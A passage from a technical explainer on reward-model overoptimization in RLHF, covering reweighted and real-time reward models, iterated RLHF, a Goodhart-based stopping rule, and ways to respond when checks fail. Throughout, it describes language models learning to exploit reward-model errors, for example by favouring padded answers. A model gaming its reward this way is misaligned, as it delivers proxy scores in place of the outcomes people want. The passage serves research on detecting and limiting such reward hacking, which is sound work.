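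A larger reward model supplied the training labels and scored the results. The table shows how often it scored the trained model's summaries higher than reference summaries.

| Language model | Fixed reward model | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |

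Much of this gain may have little to do with the weights. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training scored 59.6% and the full method scored 71.7%. Moving the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model scored 67.5%. The weights were also nearly equal. Raw weights would let a few comparisons dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more likely then counts at most about 1% more. Their comparison has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights. A freshly trained reward model may help mainly because the language model has not yet learned to exploit the new reward model's errors.

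In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every step. They retrain only the small part that combines each response with the language model's internal activations to produce a score. For each prompt, they label the response that the reward model scores highest as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser. With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. With a different model, the win rate on summaries rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to as much as 78.6%.

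Labels of this kind can't correct a reward model that ranks a bad response first. If it ranks a padded answer first, training on the new comparison strengthens its preference for padding. Huang and colleagues argue that the activations supply new information, and one of their controls is consistent with this. Without the activations, similar updates raised the AlpacaEval score to only 31.0% and lowered the win rate on summaries to 66.9%, well below that of a fixed reward model. However, the higher accuracy was measured on a fixed set of held-out preferences, so it does not show that the reward model ranks the current responses correctly. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model at every step, using groups of current responses to the same prompt.

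Repeating the whole cycle with fresh labels is more expensive but can correct such errors. In simulations that used a gold-standard reward model in place of people, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank over successive rounds as the reward models improved, though the gains levelled off after three rounds and overoptimization never disappeared. Starting each round from the original language model was the most robust option but left less room for optimization.

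### Stopping without measuring the true metric

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule for when nobody can measure the true reward during training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so total reward is a linear function of these frequencies and rises fastest in one direction. The rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and true rewards rise fastest.

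At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction. Later it runs into limits on what any policy can do, and has to move along those limits at an increasing angle φ to the proxy's direction. The angle between the move and the true reward's direction may then be as large as φ + θ. Once that exceeds 90°, the true reward can fall. This happens when

cos φ < sin θ

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, as a fraction of the highest possible rate, so calculating it doesn't require the true reward. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the rate falls below half its maximum.

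In 30,400 tests on small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most would still be rising.

If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the reward-learning method and its data, or from some measurements of the true reward. This is difficult for a learned surrogate, because the bound has to cover behaviour that training has not yet produced, where the surrogate's errors are unknown. Calculating how often a policy takes each action in each state also takes a lot of computation in large environments. The printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round and continues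 when it should stop, so implementations should follow the theorem instead.

### Choosing a response

Each of the main responses to a failed check requires different evidence.

| Response | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A measured fall in e, or a reliable bound on the proxy's angle | A noisy measurement ends a good run |
| Return to a checkpoint | e measured on the same inputs for each saved model | The chosen model was only lucky in its measurements |
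| Limit distance from the start | e measured at several limits | Harm occurs within the limit, or real gains lie outside it |
| Refit the surrogate | New values of e on and around current outputs | Training becomes unstable, or the new surrogate has a poor slope |

Stopping is the easiest response, but by the time a fall in e is clear, the model is already past its best, so it usually makes sense to return to an earlier checkpoint as well. Picking the checkpoint with the best score brings back the optimizer's curse on a small scale. If twenty saved models are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the one with the best score will appear about 0.04 better than it is. Measuring the chosen model again on fresh inputs removes this bias. But if training then resumes against the same surrogate with the same settings, it will probably lead to the same errors again.

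A limit on distance from the reference point takes effect before any check fails, which is why the KL penalty is a standard part of training language models. But distance is only a rough guide to error. Ackermann and colleagues tried different strengths of the penalty with an ordinary reward model, and even the best setting scored below their full method. Moving the reference point after each refit lets the model move further, but it also removes the limit on its total distance from its original behaviour over many rounds.

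Refitting is the only one of the four responses that corrects the surrogate, so it is the natural choice when e is easy to compute or the run has much further to go. However, it uses up measurements and requires new thresholds, baselines and spot-checks afterwards.

If a low trust-region ratio recovers with shorter steps, the optimizer should make smaller updates. If the ratio stays low and nearby measurements show that better outputs exist, the surrogate should be refitted. When an alarm is based only on ensemble spread or distance from the data, the first response should be to measure e, because unfamiliar outputs can still be good. If e itself is flawed, as when a click at the start of a recording raises its PESQ score, refitting worsens the problem because a more accurate surrogate also reproduces the flaw more accurately.
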